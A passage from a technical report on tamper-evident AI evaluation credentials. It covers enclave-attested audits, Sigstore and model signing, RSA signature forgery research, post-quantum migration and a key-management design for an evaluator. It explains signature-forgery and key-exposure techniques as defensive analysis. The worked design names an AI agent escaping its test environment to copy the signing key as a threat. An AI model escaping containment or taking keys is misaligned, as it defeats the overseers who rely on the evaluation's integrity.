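3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
4. The test program outputs one overall result. The enclave produces a second attestation, which binds the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the result, and publishes it in a public log.
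5. The enclave shuts down and its secret key disappears with its memory.

Nobody types in the score, and changing it afterwards would invalidate the attestation, provided the attestation includes the result. In the paper's text, the second attestation does include it, but the printed pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the attestation command and publishes the result separately. An operator who followed the pseudocode literally could publish a different score next to a genuine attestation.

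The protocol also leaves room for selective reporting. A developer could test ten slightly different versions of a model and let only the best result reach the log. The auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new enclave, so it can count the runs, but a buyer who reads only the log cannot. The auditor should therefore publish the number of runs.

Schnabl and colleagues leave out protection against replayed attestations for brevity. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) includes it in a similar scheme for records of what an AI agent did. The checker supplies a fresh random number, and the security chip signs it together with the hash of the outcome. The trial used a stand-in for the model's hash, and the scheme has yet to be tested on real hardware with a real model. The paper also explains that outsiders can't simply rerun a model to check its output, because many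 models generate text partly at random and parallel processors round numbers differently from run to run.

### Costs and model size

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a graphics card. Speed and cost are per token (a word or part of a word).

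| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics card, but by their figures, that is the ratio for the four-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much.

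A small test of 100,000 tokens costs less than six dollars in the enclave but takes about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the graphics card. An agent evaluation that uses 100 million tokens would keep one enclave busy for more than 20 months. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics cards with built-in enclave support, such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce the cost overhead to about five times. In mid-2025 that support didn't extend to several cards working together, so a larger model would still have had to fit on one card.

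A developer may also want to test a compressed model but sell the original. In a separate protocol, the enclave does the compression and attests that the compressed model came from the original, but the two may still behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because the two set-ups also handled different lengths of text. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this kind of problem a "verifiability gap" in its full title. A credential should state which version was tested.

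In the last protocol, an enclave loads the model, confirms that its hash matches the one in the log, and answers a user's prompt. It returns the answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the earlier score. The owner of an agent with an AgentDID credential could perhaps swap the model and keep the score, but here the swap would change the hash. However, the provider would have to serve every user from enclaves, which is unrealistic at two tokens per second.

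### Publishing the approved configuration in advance

An attestation shows which test ran, but a relying party also needs to know which test should have run. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a public commitment for this. The setting is a funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, and the applicants want evidence that everyone faced the same model and rules. The process would work like this:

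1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed manifest in a transparency log. The manifest contains the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software.
2. The agency hashes each proposal as it arrives. It then strips out hidden text and other content that could carry instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
3. An enclave starts and attests to what it has loaded. A verifier independent of the agency compares this attestation with the manifest.
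4. The model scores the proposal. The enclave signs the hashes, the scores and an independent timestamp with a key that it created for this session.
5. The agency adds the signed bundle to a log, and a human panel makes the final decision.

Because the manifest is public before scoring starts, the agency can't change the rules later and claim they were always the same. An evaluation body could publish hashes of its test plans in the same way.

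The agency could still approve a bad manifest, or replace a good one just before a funding round. Bicakci calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer a regulator or another independent body to keep the manifest. An evaluation body should have the oversight body keep its manifest for the same reason.

A second weakness is that the cleaning takes place outside the enclave. A dishonest employee could delete an inconvenient paragraph along with the hidden text, and the enclave would score what was left. An auditor with the original file could detect this by repeating the cleaning. Evaluators face the same risk if they tidy up a model's answers before grading them, so they should keep the raw answers. Bicakci presents a design without a prototype or measurements, and says that attestation doesn't show that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct.

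### When the provider controls the enclave

Many evaluators can reach a commercial model only over the internet, under a name that the provider chooses. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) measured how little such a name specifies about the system behind it. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each response included a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that produced the response.

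For each model name, they counted between 37 and 223 different codes across 11,600 responses. The dated May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI presents as fixed, had the fewest codes at 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses. These figures don't prove that the weights changed, because a new code may reflect different hardware rather than a different model. But an outsider can't tell which of the two changed, and OpenAI has since deprecated the field that contains the codes.

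Attestation would solve this in principle, because any change to the configuration would change the measurement. Ristea and Mavroudis object that it offers no protection against a provider who "controls the attestation infrastructure end-to-end". Amazon, for example, sells its own AI models. If it evaluated one in a Nitro enclave, it would also supply the chip, run the machine and sign the attestation, so a buyer would have to rely almost entirely on Amazon's word.

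The objection is correct, but it applies fully only when one company controls every part. The parties can use another company's chips, place the machine with a neutral host, and publish the enclave's software so that anyone can rebuild it. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A relying party that requires all the attestations can then be deceived only if every type of enclave fails. However, this weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the test.

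Researchers have shown that a person with physical access to a machine can sometimes get around an enclave's protection, and Schnabl and colleagues cite one such attack from May 2025. Attestation identifies the software version, so relying parties can reject enclave software with known flaws, but it doesn't show who has had access to the machine. A developer that runs the enclave in its own data centre has the access, the time and a commercial motive to tamper with it. Moving the machine to the evaluator would make the developer worry about the security of its weights, which is a good argument for a neutral host.

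A zero-knowledge proof could in theory remove the need to trust the chip maker, because it shows mathematically that a computation ran correctly, without revealing the model or the questions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes Attestable Audits and similar work as an alternative that requires less computation, and Bicakci considers zero-knowledge proofs too slow for large language models at present.

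Ristea and Mavroudis write that commercial use of attestation would need the provider's cooperation and key management that doesn't yet exist for AI systems. Without that cooperation, an evaluator can regularly send the model a set of test prompts and watch for changes in its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some of the prompts secret, because a provider that knows them all could adjust a new model to give the old answers. These tests can reveal a change, but they can't prove that nothing has changed.

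### One Sigstore signature, from login to deleted key

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software with an account they already have, and it needs no special processor. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021. Several major package registries, including PyPI, npm and Maven, have adopted it.

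Suppose an evaluator signs a credential at 14:00. According to Sigstore's guide and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, the process is as follows:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory. It never writes the secret key to disk.
2. The program obtains an identity token, a signed statement from a login provider about who is logged in. A person logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and an automated job gets its token from the platform on which it runs.
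3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the secret key. Fulcio checks the token against the login provider's public key.
4. Fulcio enters a certificate in a public log and returns it to the program. The certificate ties the public key to the account.
5. The program signs the credential's hash and has a timestamping service confirm the time of the signature.
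6. The program sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and gets back a proof of inclusion.
7. The program deletes the secret key.

The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to the security company Evertrust, so it expires at 14:10. A buyer can still check the credential a year later. The buyer's software confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate to the expected account, that the signature is valid and in the log, and that the timestamp falls between 14:00 and 14:10. The evaluator doesn't have to list old public keys or plan key replacements. A thief who copied the signing key could use it for only minutes, unlike Microsoft's stolen key, which still worked after seven years.

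The timestamp matters because a false one would let the thief use the key after 14:10. Rekor originally supplied the time itself, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* notes that an intruder who controlled Rekor could make a late signature look valid. The current version, announced in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* in October 2025, leaves timestamps to a separate service. Sigstore also planned to have witnesses countersign the log, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists this as part of the new version. Sigstore starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, which is another reason to keep the proof of inclusion with each credential.

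### Valid signatures on malicious software

Someone who takes over the login doesn't need to steal a key, because Fulcio will certify a new one on request. On 11 May 2026, Kurmi (2026) reported that attackers were publishing malicious versions of TanStack, a popular family of web programming tools, through the project's own release system. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, counts 84 malicious packages, all with valid signed statements of origin. The attackers got their code into a genuine release job and used its identity token. The statements therefore correctly named the project and the job, but SLSA concludes that they did not protect users.

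Three weeks later, an intruder used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid statements of origin, according to Unit 42, a security research team. In August, Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) described how to use Sigstore to sign "agent cards", documents that list an AI agent's identity and skills. It praises the method because there is "nothing to rotate, nothing to store in a vault, nothing to leak". That is a fair description of the keys, but the June attack shows that access to the login still needs guarding. PyPI warns in its *security model* that such signing is no substitute for limiting who can start a publishing job.

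Red Hat's system has another gap that an evaluator should avoid. Even in strict mode, it rejects cards with a bad signature but accepts unsigned ones, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An intruder who can replace a card could pass this check by removing the signature.

Kurmi's company found the TanStack attack with a tool that analyses package contents. A monitor that only looked for unfamiliar names in Sigstore's log would probably have missed it, because the names were right. An evaluator's monitor would have a better chance if it also had the evaluation schedule. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves this monitoring to users and warns that misuse may go unnoticed if nobody does it.

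The choice of login provider is awkward for AI evaluation because Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both develop AI models. An evaluator that tests a Google model and signs through a Google account relies on Google not to issue a false identity token. Google would risk a great deal by issuing one, and the forgery would leave a public record, but the evaluator can avoid the problem by requiring a second signature through an unrelated provider or by running its own copy of Sigstore with its own login system.

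### Signing a model and signing its score

A credential has to identify the model it describes, and a model usually consists of several large files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the format works for any type of model. That file has the same layout as a Sigstore signature, but the signer can use an ordinary key or a conventional certificate instead of Sigstore's temporary keys.

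To check a model, the user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. It can also combine the hashes into a single root hash, which other documents can use to refer to the model, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security. An evaluation credential could contain this root hash instead of the model's name.

The best-known adopter, the chip maker NVIDIA, has used the format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But NVIDIA signs with its own private key and certificate, so it still has a permanent key to guard. It also tells customers to download the certificate from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would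 still succeed. Customers can guard against this by saving the certificate once and confirming it through another channel.

Few users seem to check the signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies such as NVIDIA sign their models, but checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. Red Hat supplies a tool that checks a model before a program can load it.

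The OpenSSF format doesn't yet cover evaluation results. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a model has a certain hash, claims about how it was made, and claims that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The OpenSSF format handles the hash. In 2025 its developers planned to add fields for further information and signed statements about a model's origin. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* still described the format in July 2026 as a signature over file hashes.

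CoSAI notes that other organisations can make claims about a model in separate signed statements, and Sigstore can sign any file. An evaluator could therefore put the model's root hash in a credential and sign it with Sigstore today, without waiting for the extension. The evaluator would need only access to the model's files, not the developer's signature on the model.

### Who could still forge a credential

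An issuer with temporary keys depends on other people's permanent ones. The chip maker has an attestation key, the login provider has a key for identity tokens, and Fulcio has one for certificates. Sigstore's threat model lists what an intruder could do with each part of its system, and the same exercise works for enclaves:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | What could limit the damage |
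|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's attestation key | Attest to a false result for any model and test | A second attestation from another maker's enclave |
| One login account | Sign as that account | Two-factor login, and a monitor with the evaluation schedule |
| A login provider | Sign as any of its users | The same monitor, or a second signature through another provider |
| Fulcio | Sign as any user of any provider | The public certificate log, and a new certificate authority |
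| Rekor | Hide genuine signatures or show people different histories | Monitors and witnesses |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace Fulcio and both logs | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore can't recover without the root keys |

The root keys sign the list of keys that users' software should accept for Fulcio, Rekor and the other services. Five people each hold one key offline, and three of them must sign any change to the main keys. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced a live-streamed ceremony for 18 June 2021 at which the first five holders would create their keys on hardware tokens. Two worked for Red Hat and one each for Google, New York University and Purdue University, so no employer had enough keys to act alone. Sigstore planned to renew the list every four months and to replace each holder after about a year and a half.

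Fulcio's key is harder to protect because Fulcio uses it to sign every certificate, at any hour. Fulcio can keep the key in an HSM or a managed key service, but a quorum can't approve each use. An evaluator that runs its own Sigstore to avoid relying on Google or Microsoft has to protect this key and a set of root keys. For a small evaluator that issues a few credentials a week, a single HSM would probably be less work.

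## The cryptographic findings of 2026 and the replacement of signature algorithms

An HSM and a quorum limit who can use a signing key, but they don't help if someone can produce valid signatures without the key. Two announcements in late 2026 made this a practical concern. In September, researchers at the University of California San Diego published a way to forge certain RSA signatures without recovering the key. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses they had found in cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. An issuer whose credentials must stay verifiable for years therefore needs a plan for replacing its signature algorithm as well as its keys.

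### Forging RSA signatures without the key

RSA is older than ECDSA and still common. The signer publishes a large number n and a small exponent e, and keeps a second exponent, d, secret. In textbook RSA, the simplest form, the signature on a number m is mᵈ modulo n. A relying party raises the signature to the power e modulo n and checks that the result is m.

Multiplying two textbook signatures gives a valid signature on the product of the two numbers. Here is an example with a tiny key, n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27:

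| Number | Signature | Check: signature cubed, modulo 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 5,832 leaves 2 |
| 3 | 42 | 74,088 leaves 3 |
| 6 | 18 × 42 = 756, which leaves 41 | 68,921 leaves 6 |

The signer made the signatures on 2 and 3. Anyone could then make the one on 6 without knowing d.

An attacker facing a real key asks for signatures on a huge collection of suitable numbers and searches for a way to combine them into a signature on the number they want. Antoine Joux, David Naccache and Emmanuel Thomé showed in 2007 that this can be faster than factoring n, which would reveal d. Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, points out that the new part is the implementation. The San Diego team forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key using 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) over five months. OpenNET's *Метод атаки, значительно сокращающий ресурсы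 для подделки цифровых подписей RSA* (2026) estimates that factoring such a key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. In November, Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reported that Google DeepMind had cut the computing required by a factor of 3.5.

The attacker also needs a signer, such as a login service or an HSM, that will sign numbers the attacker chooses. OpenNET gives the number of requests as 2³² (about 4.3 billion) for a 1,024-bit key and 2⁴³ (about 8.8 trillion) for the 2,048-bit keys in Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people show a website they have passed a check without revealing who they are. An HSM that makes 1,000 signatures a second would take about 50 days to answer 2³² requests and about 279 years to answer 2⁴³.

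| Type of signature | Does the attack work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook RSA | Yes | The signer accepts any number |
| Blind RSA, as in Privacy Pass | Yes | The signer can't see what it signs, so it can't insist on a format |
| RSA with standard padding | No | The signer puts the hash into a long pattern, so the attacker can't choose the numbers |
| ECDSA and Ed25519 | No | They use different mathematics |

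In *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, Ferreira (2026) names privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets for a state. An evaluation body has little reason to use blind signatures, but it may still be exposed through its HSM. Many devices offer a "raw" RSA command that leaves the padding to the connected computer. If the key permits this command, an intruder with a stolen login could collect enough raw signatures to forge correctly padded credentials later, even after the issuer cancels the login. An issuer that uses RSA should turn off the raw command for its signing key. It should also retire any 1,024-bit keys, which are already deprecated, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

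### The December statement

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same joint statement on 5 December.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models | The models, the methods and the exact dates |
| Location | In the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The names of the algorithms, and whether an attacker could forge signatures, read encrypted data or both |
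| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | The cost of an attack and the key sizes within reach |

The companies said that the weaknesses have always existed and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which specify algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Such computers could eventually break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

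On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the same move, and had called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a joint statement from the same day, in which the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack were so expensive that only a state would pay for it, and only against a few valuable targets. The top-level key of a large evaluation body might be one of those targets.

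*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects other reactions. British cybersecurity officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in current use, and they also saw "no immediate threat". Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

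That is the sensible assumption for an issuer, since nobody has publicly ruled out either family. It covers ECDSA, Ed25519 and the threshold signatures that FROST produces. Someone who could compute the secret number d from the public point Q would sign on their own computer, so the issuer's HSM would log nothing and no quorum member would receive a request.

A public log would still help somewhat, because a forger has to show that the credential is in it. But log operators and witnesses often sign with elliptic-curve keys too, so the same forger might be able to fake a log state. The log's hashes don't depend on those curves, and monitors with honest copies of the log would expose the fake.

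### The post-quantum signature standards

NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA, formerly called Dilithium, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both take more space than elliptic-curve signatures:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
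| ML-DSA-44 (smallest version) | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 (largest version) | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |

The extra space matters for websites, which send signatures with every new connection, but hardly matters for an evaluator. A thousand ML-DSA-44 signatures a day, one per credential, add 2.4 megabytes. SLH-DSA signs slowly, so it is better suited to a root key that signs a list of working keys a few times a year.

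An evaluator with US national security customers has less choice of algorithm, because CNSA 2.0, the NSA's algorithm list for national security systems, prescribes ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a CNSA 2.0 deadline falls on 1 January 2027, and that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms again later.

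Organizations that sign evaluation credentials may need to replace their signature algorithms. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check this result because the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic later published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA. According to Design & Reuse's *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security*, independent reviewers called its scale "galactic" and the attack completely impractical. The December weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

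### Bernstein's case for two signatures

A small programming mistake can expose an ML-DSA key even if the mathematics is sound. In June 2026 Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design Ed25519, demonstrated how in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*.

An ML-DSA signature, like a signer's answer in FROST, hides the secret key s behind a random part y: z = cs + y. The challenge c is public, and each of the four letters stands for a long list of numbers. The signer has to pick every number in y separately. Bernstein changed the software so that the numbers in y came in identical pairs, a mistake a programmer could make by copying a line of code and forgetting to edit part of it.

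Subtracting one number in z from its neighbour then cancels y and leaves an equation whose only unknowns are the secret numbers. For ML-DSA-44, each signature gives 512 such equations, so two signatures give 1,024, as many as there are unknowns. Given the public key and two signatures, Bernstein's program computed a working equivalent of the secret key in one second on a laptop. The faulty software worked normally with correct software and passed typical tests. The two official Dilithium implementations of 2017 contained this type of bug.

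A second demonstration was just as fast. It copied the PlayStation 3 fault, in which Sony reused the same random number across its ECDSA signatures. Such faults can also persist. Bernstein cites an analysis by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) in which flaws in three major cryptographic libraries stayed exploitable for just over five years on average.

Agarwal's *Shall Destroy, Did Not* describes a fault in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. After signing with ML-DSA, the library released a block of memory without erasing the secret key from it. Other code running in the same process could read the key and forge signatures from then on. wolfSSL fixed this in April 2026 but classed it as a bug rather than a vulnerability. An evaluator can avoid this kind of exposure by running its signing program as a separate process that loads no plug-ins.

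Bernstein proposes signing everything twice, with Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and having relying parties check both signatures. Bernstein estimates that attackers will be able to break far fewer of these pairs than ML-DSA keys used alone, even for years after the first quantum attack. The estimates depend on assumed bug rates, but the basic argument is simply that a forger has to defeat both schemes.

Bernstein also quotes the opposite advice, to go straight to ML-DSA-44 because combined signatures "will only slow us down". That objection is reasonable for the web, where many software makers have to agree on each format, but weaker for an evaluator that supplies its own checking program and would add only 64 bytes to each credential.

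The December statement came six months after Bernstein's paper. If the undisclosed weaknesses concern elliptic curves, the Ed25519 signature adds less protection than Bernstein estimated. The signature would still stop an attacker who had found an ML-DSA bug but didn't know how to exploit those weaknesses. An evaluator that wants a second signature without elliptic curves could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA.

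### Putting two signatures on a credential

W3C's credential format allows several signatures on one credential. The issuer signs the same content with an Ed25519 key and an ML-DSA key, preferably held in HSMs from different makers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone becomes able to forge Ed25519 signatures during a credential's lifetime, and a 5% chance for ML-DSA. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If one HSM holds both keys and has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes them, the chance that someone can forge both signatures rises to about 2%.

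As with any multi-signature, relying parties' software must reject a credential unless both signatures are valid. The issuer should put this requirement in its list of accepted keys, because a forger can write anything in the credential itself. The root key that signs this list should be the first to move to a post-quantum algorithm, since someone who could forge its signature could remove the requirement.

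The list also needs a start date for the rule, so that older credentials with one signature remain valid. As with retired keys, software must compare that date with independent evidence of when the credential existed.

### HSMs and key services with ML-DSA

Amazon's managed key service has offered ML-DSA since June 2025. Google's introduced ML-DSA and SLH-DSA as a preview in February 2025, at first only for keys held in software instead of an HSM. A product can also support an algorithm without having certification for it. wolfSSL's FIPS 140-3 certificate, for example, did not cover ML-DSA when Agarwal wrote in April 2026, though an application that included it was pending. Before ordering, an evaluator should ask the supplier:

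- Which versions of ML-DSA or SLH-DSA does the product support?
- Does the HSM compute the signature itself, or does a program on the connected computer do it?
- Does the FIPS 140-3 certificate cover this algorithm in this firmware version?
- How does the owner back up a post-quantum key, and which algorithm encrypts the backup?

Backups need attention because an attacker can copy an encrypted key today and decrypt it years later. CalyxOS encrypts its signing keys with AES, which uses one shared secret and no public key. Anthropic's July work also included an attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds than products use. karalabe describes an alternative in which one HSM encrypts a key with another HSM's public key. This is riskier if the public key is an RSA or elliptic-curve key.

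Bernstein's attack programs are open source. An evaluator could run them on test signatures from a new device before publishing the device's public key. This would catch only the two faults they exploit, but those faults are easy to make and normal tests miss them.

### Re-signing old credentials

An issuer needs a record of how it signed each credential to know what to replace. The record should give the credential's hash, the algorithm and its version, the key, the software or firmware release, and the position in the log. For example, the wolfSSL fault affected releases 5.7.2 to 5.9.0, so an issuer that had recorded only "ML-DSA" could not tell which of its keys to replace.

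Old credentials need new protection before anyone can forge the old signatures. Afterwards, a genuine ECDSA credential from 2026 and a forgery with the same date would look equally valid. The log provides a way to separate them. Suppose it holds 120,000 credentials on 1 March 2027:

1. The oversight body compares the log with the evaluation records and investigates any credential without a match, so that the new signatures don't confirm an old forgery.
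2. The log operator, the witnesses and an independent timestamping service sign the log's current root hash with post-quantum keys. One signature from each covers all 120,000 entries.
3. The issuer attaches an inclusion proof against this root to every credential still in use. The proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.
4. The issuer signs a short renewal notice with its new key. The notice contains the hash of the old credential and its original date, and makes clear that nobody repeated the evaluation.

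A relying party in 2030 can then verify the renewal and confirm that the credential existed on 1 March 2027, even if ECDSA has since failed. Someone who learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2028 can backdate a false credential to 2026 but can't produce a proof that links it to the March 2027 root.

Step 2 doesn't require relying parties to change their software, so an issuer could arrange it well before being ready to sign new credentials with ML-DSA. Issuers have good reason to do so early, because outsiders don't know how close the undisclosed attacks are to practical use.

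Digital archives have a similar procedure. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to renew a timestamp before its signature algorithm weakens. If the hash function is weakening, the standard requires the archive to hash the original documents again with a stronger one. An evaluator whose public log contains only hashes would need to have kept the complete credentials to do this.

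## A worked design for an evaluation body

This design is for an imaginary evaluator, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The evaluator has twelve employees and issues about 400 credentials a month. Most cover routine benchmark results, and about ten cover safety evaluations of models before release. The evaluator signs them all with one key, stored in a file on one server. Five employees can log in to that server, which also hosts the program that runs the tests. Any of the five could copy the file without leaving a trace, and so could an AI agent that escaped its test environment.

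The evaluator also has an oversight body with three members, each from a different outside organisation. A part-time engineer works for the body and doesn't report to the evaluator's management.

### How a managed key service works

With a managed key service, the customer's program requests each signature over the internet from the cloud provider's HSMs. A signature from Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) takes five steps:

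1. The program identifies itself with a temporary login credential.
2. It sends the hash of the document, the key's identifier and the name of the signature algorithm.
3. The service checks whether the key's policy allows this program to sign.
4. An HSM computes the signature, and the service returns it.
5. The service adds an entry to CloudTrail, the customer's record of requests.

According to AWS, customers can't export a key they create in KMS, and nobody, including Amazon employees, can retrieve it in readable form. Like CalyxOS, this evaluator should create a new key instead of importing the old one, which may have unknown copies.

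A key policy lists who may do what with one key. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* explains that nobody has any permission unless the customer grants it explicitly. The standard policy separates administrators, who manage the key, from users, who sign with it. However, AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves the right to sign. The standard policy also lets the account's general administrators grant access without changing the key policy. The customer can prevent this by adding a condition, given on AWS's support site, that reserves full control for the account's root user, its original login.

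The oversight body therefore creates the key in its own AWS account, with a policy that grants these permissions:

- **The approval service**, a small program that checks approvals, may request signatures and read the public key.
- **Two people on call**, one at the evaluator and one from the oversight body, may disable the key but not enable it again.
- **The root user** may do everything else, including changing the policy. One member of the oversight body keeps the password and another keeps the security key that serves as the second login factor, so neither can log in alone.

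The sample request record in AWS's *Sign* shows who asked for a signature, when, from which network address and with which key. A customer who wanted to publish a log of signed code complains in *Can Cloudtrail support KMS code signing transparency logs (e.g. by logging signatures)?* that the entries contain neither the hash nor the signature. The log on CalyxOS's device has the same gap, and it also lacks the real times and user names that Amazon's entries include. The approval service therefore has to record the hashes itself, so that the oversight body can match the two records.

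Since April 2026, the KMS console has also shown when each key was last used and the matching log entry, according to AWS (2026). If it shows a signature at 03:12 on Sunday and the approval service has no record of it, someone has used the key without going through that service.

### Which services require several people

Of the main cloud products, only AWS CloudHSM, which gives a customer dedicated devices, can require a quorum for each signature. According to AWS, the customer sets the quorum size for each key when creating or importing it. Amazon's separate Multi-party approval feature doesn't cover signing. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only certain operations in its backup and payment services.

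Google and Microsoft use quorums for administration. In Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, a quorum of administrators, for example three out of five, must approve changes to a dedicated set of HSMs, but creating and using a signing key needs no quorum. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Managed HSM deployment* recommends a quorum for recovering the HSM and an approval process for granting administrator rights. It describes no quorum for individual signatures.

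| Service | Several people for each signature | Several people for administration | Approximate price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | No | No | $1 per key, plus $0.15 per 10,000 elliptic-curve signatures |
| AWS CloudHSM | Yes | Yes | $2,336 for two devices |
| Google Cloud HSM, shared | No | No | $2.50 per elliptic-curve key, plus a small fee for use |
| Google Cloud HSM, single-tenant | No | Yes | $3,500 |
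| Azure Managed HSM | No | For recovery, and optionally for administrator rights | $2,336 |

The monthly figures are for 730 hours. The rates come from AWS's published prices, Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* and, for Azure, CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification*, which checked the rate of $3.20 an hour in June 2026. Microsoft's shared service, Key Vault Premium, is cheaper, at $5 a month per elliptic-curve key according to the software company Infisical.

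CloudHSM's quorum may not protect against approval of the wrong content. AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* explains that the person signing must supply a token that the approvers have signed. AWS shows such a token in a user-management example for an older tool. It contains a service number, a key number and a user name, but no document hash. If tokens for signing look the same, the approvers let a colleague use the key without approving a particular credential. An evaluator should test this before paying $28,000 a year for CloudHSM.

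Other HSM manufacturers offer more detailed rules for using a key. Securosys gives the example of a key that either two of five board members or four of seven security officers can use. Its rules can also include a waiting period.

This design uses KMS and puts the approval service in front of it. Each approver signs the hash of one credential, so the approval can't be used for any other. The disadvantage is that the approval service is ordinary software, so the person who maintains it can change it. By contrast, the device itself enforces the quorum in CloudHSM.

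Two parts of Amazon's approval feature are still worth copying. First, as AWS explains, a customer can't switch it off in the payment service without approval from the current team. Second, since February 2026 approvers have also had to enter a code sent by email (AWS 2026). Before that, people who managed the customer's logins could reset an approver's password and vote in that person's name, and a home-made system could easily have the same gap. An administrator who also runs the customer's email could presumably still read the code, so in this design each approver signs with a hardware token that nobody else can reset.

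### Who does what

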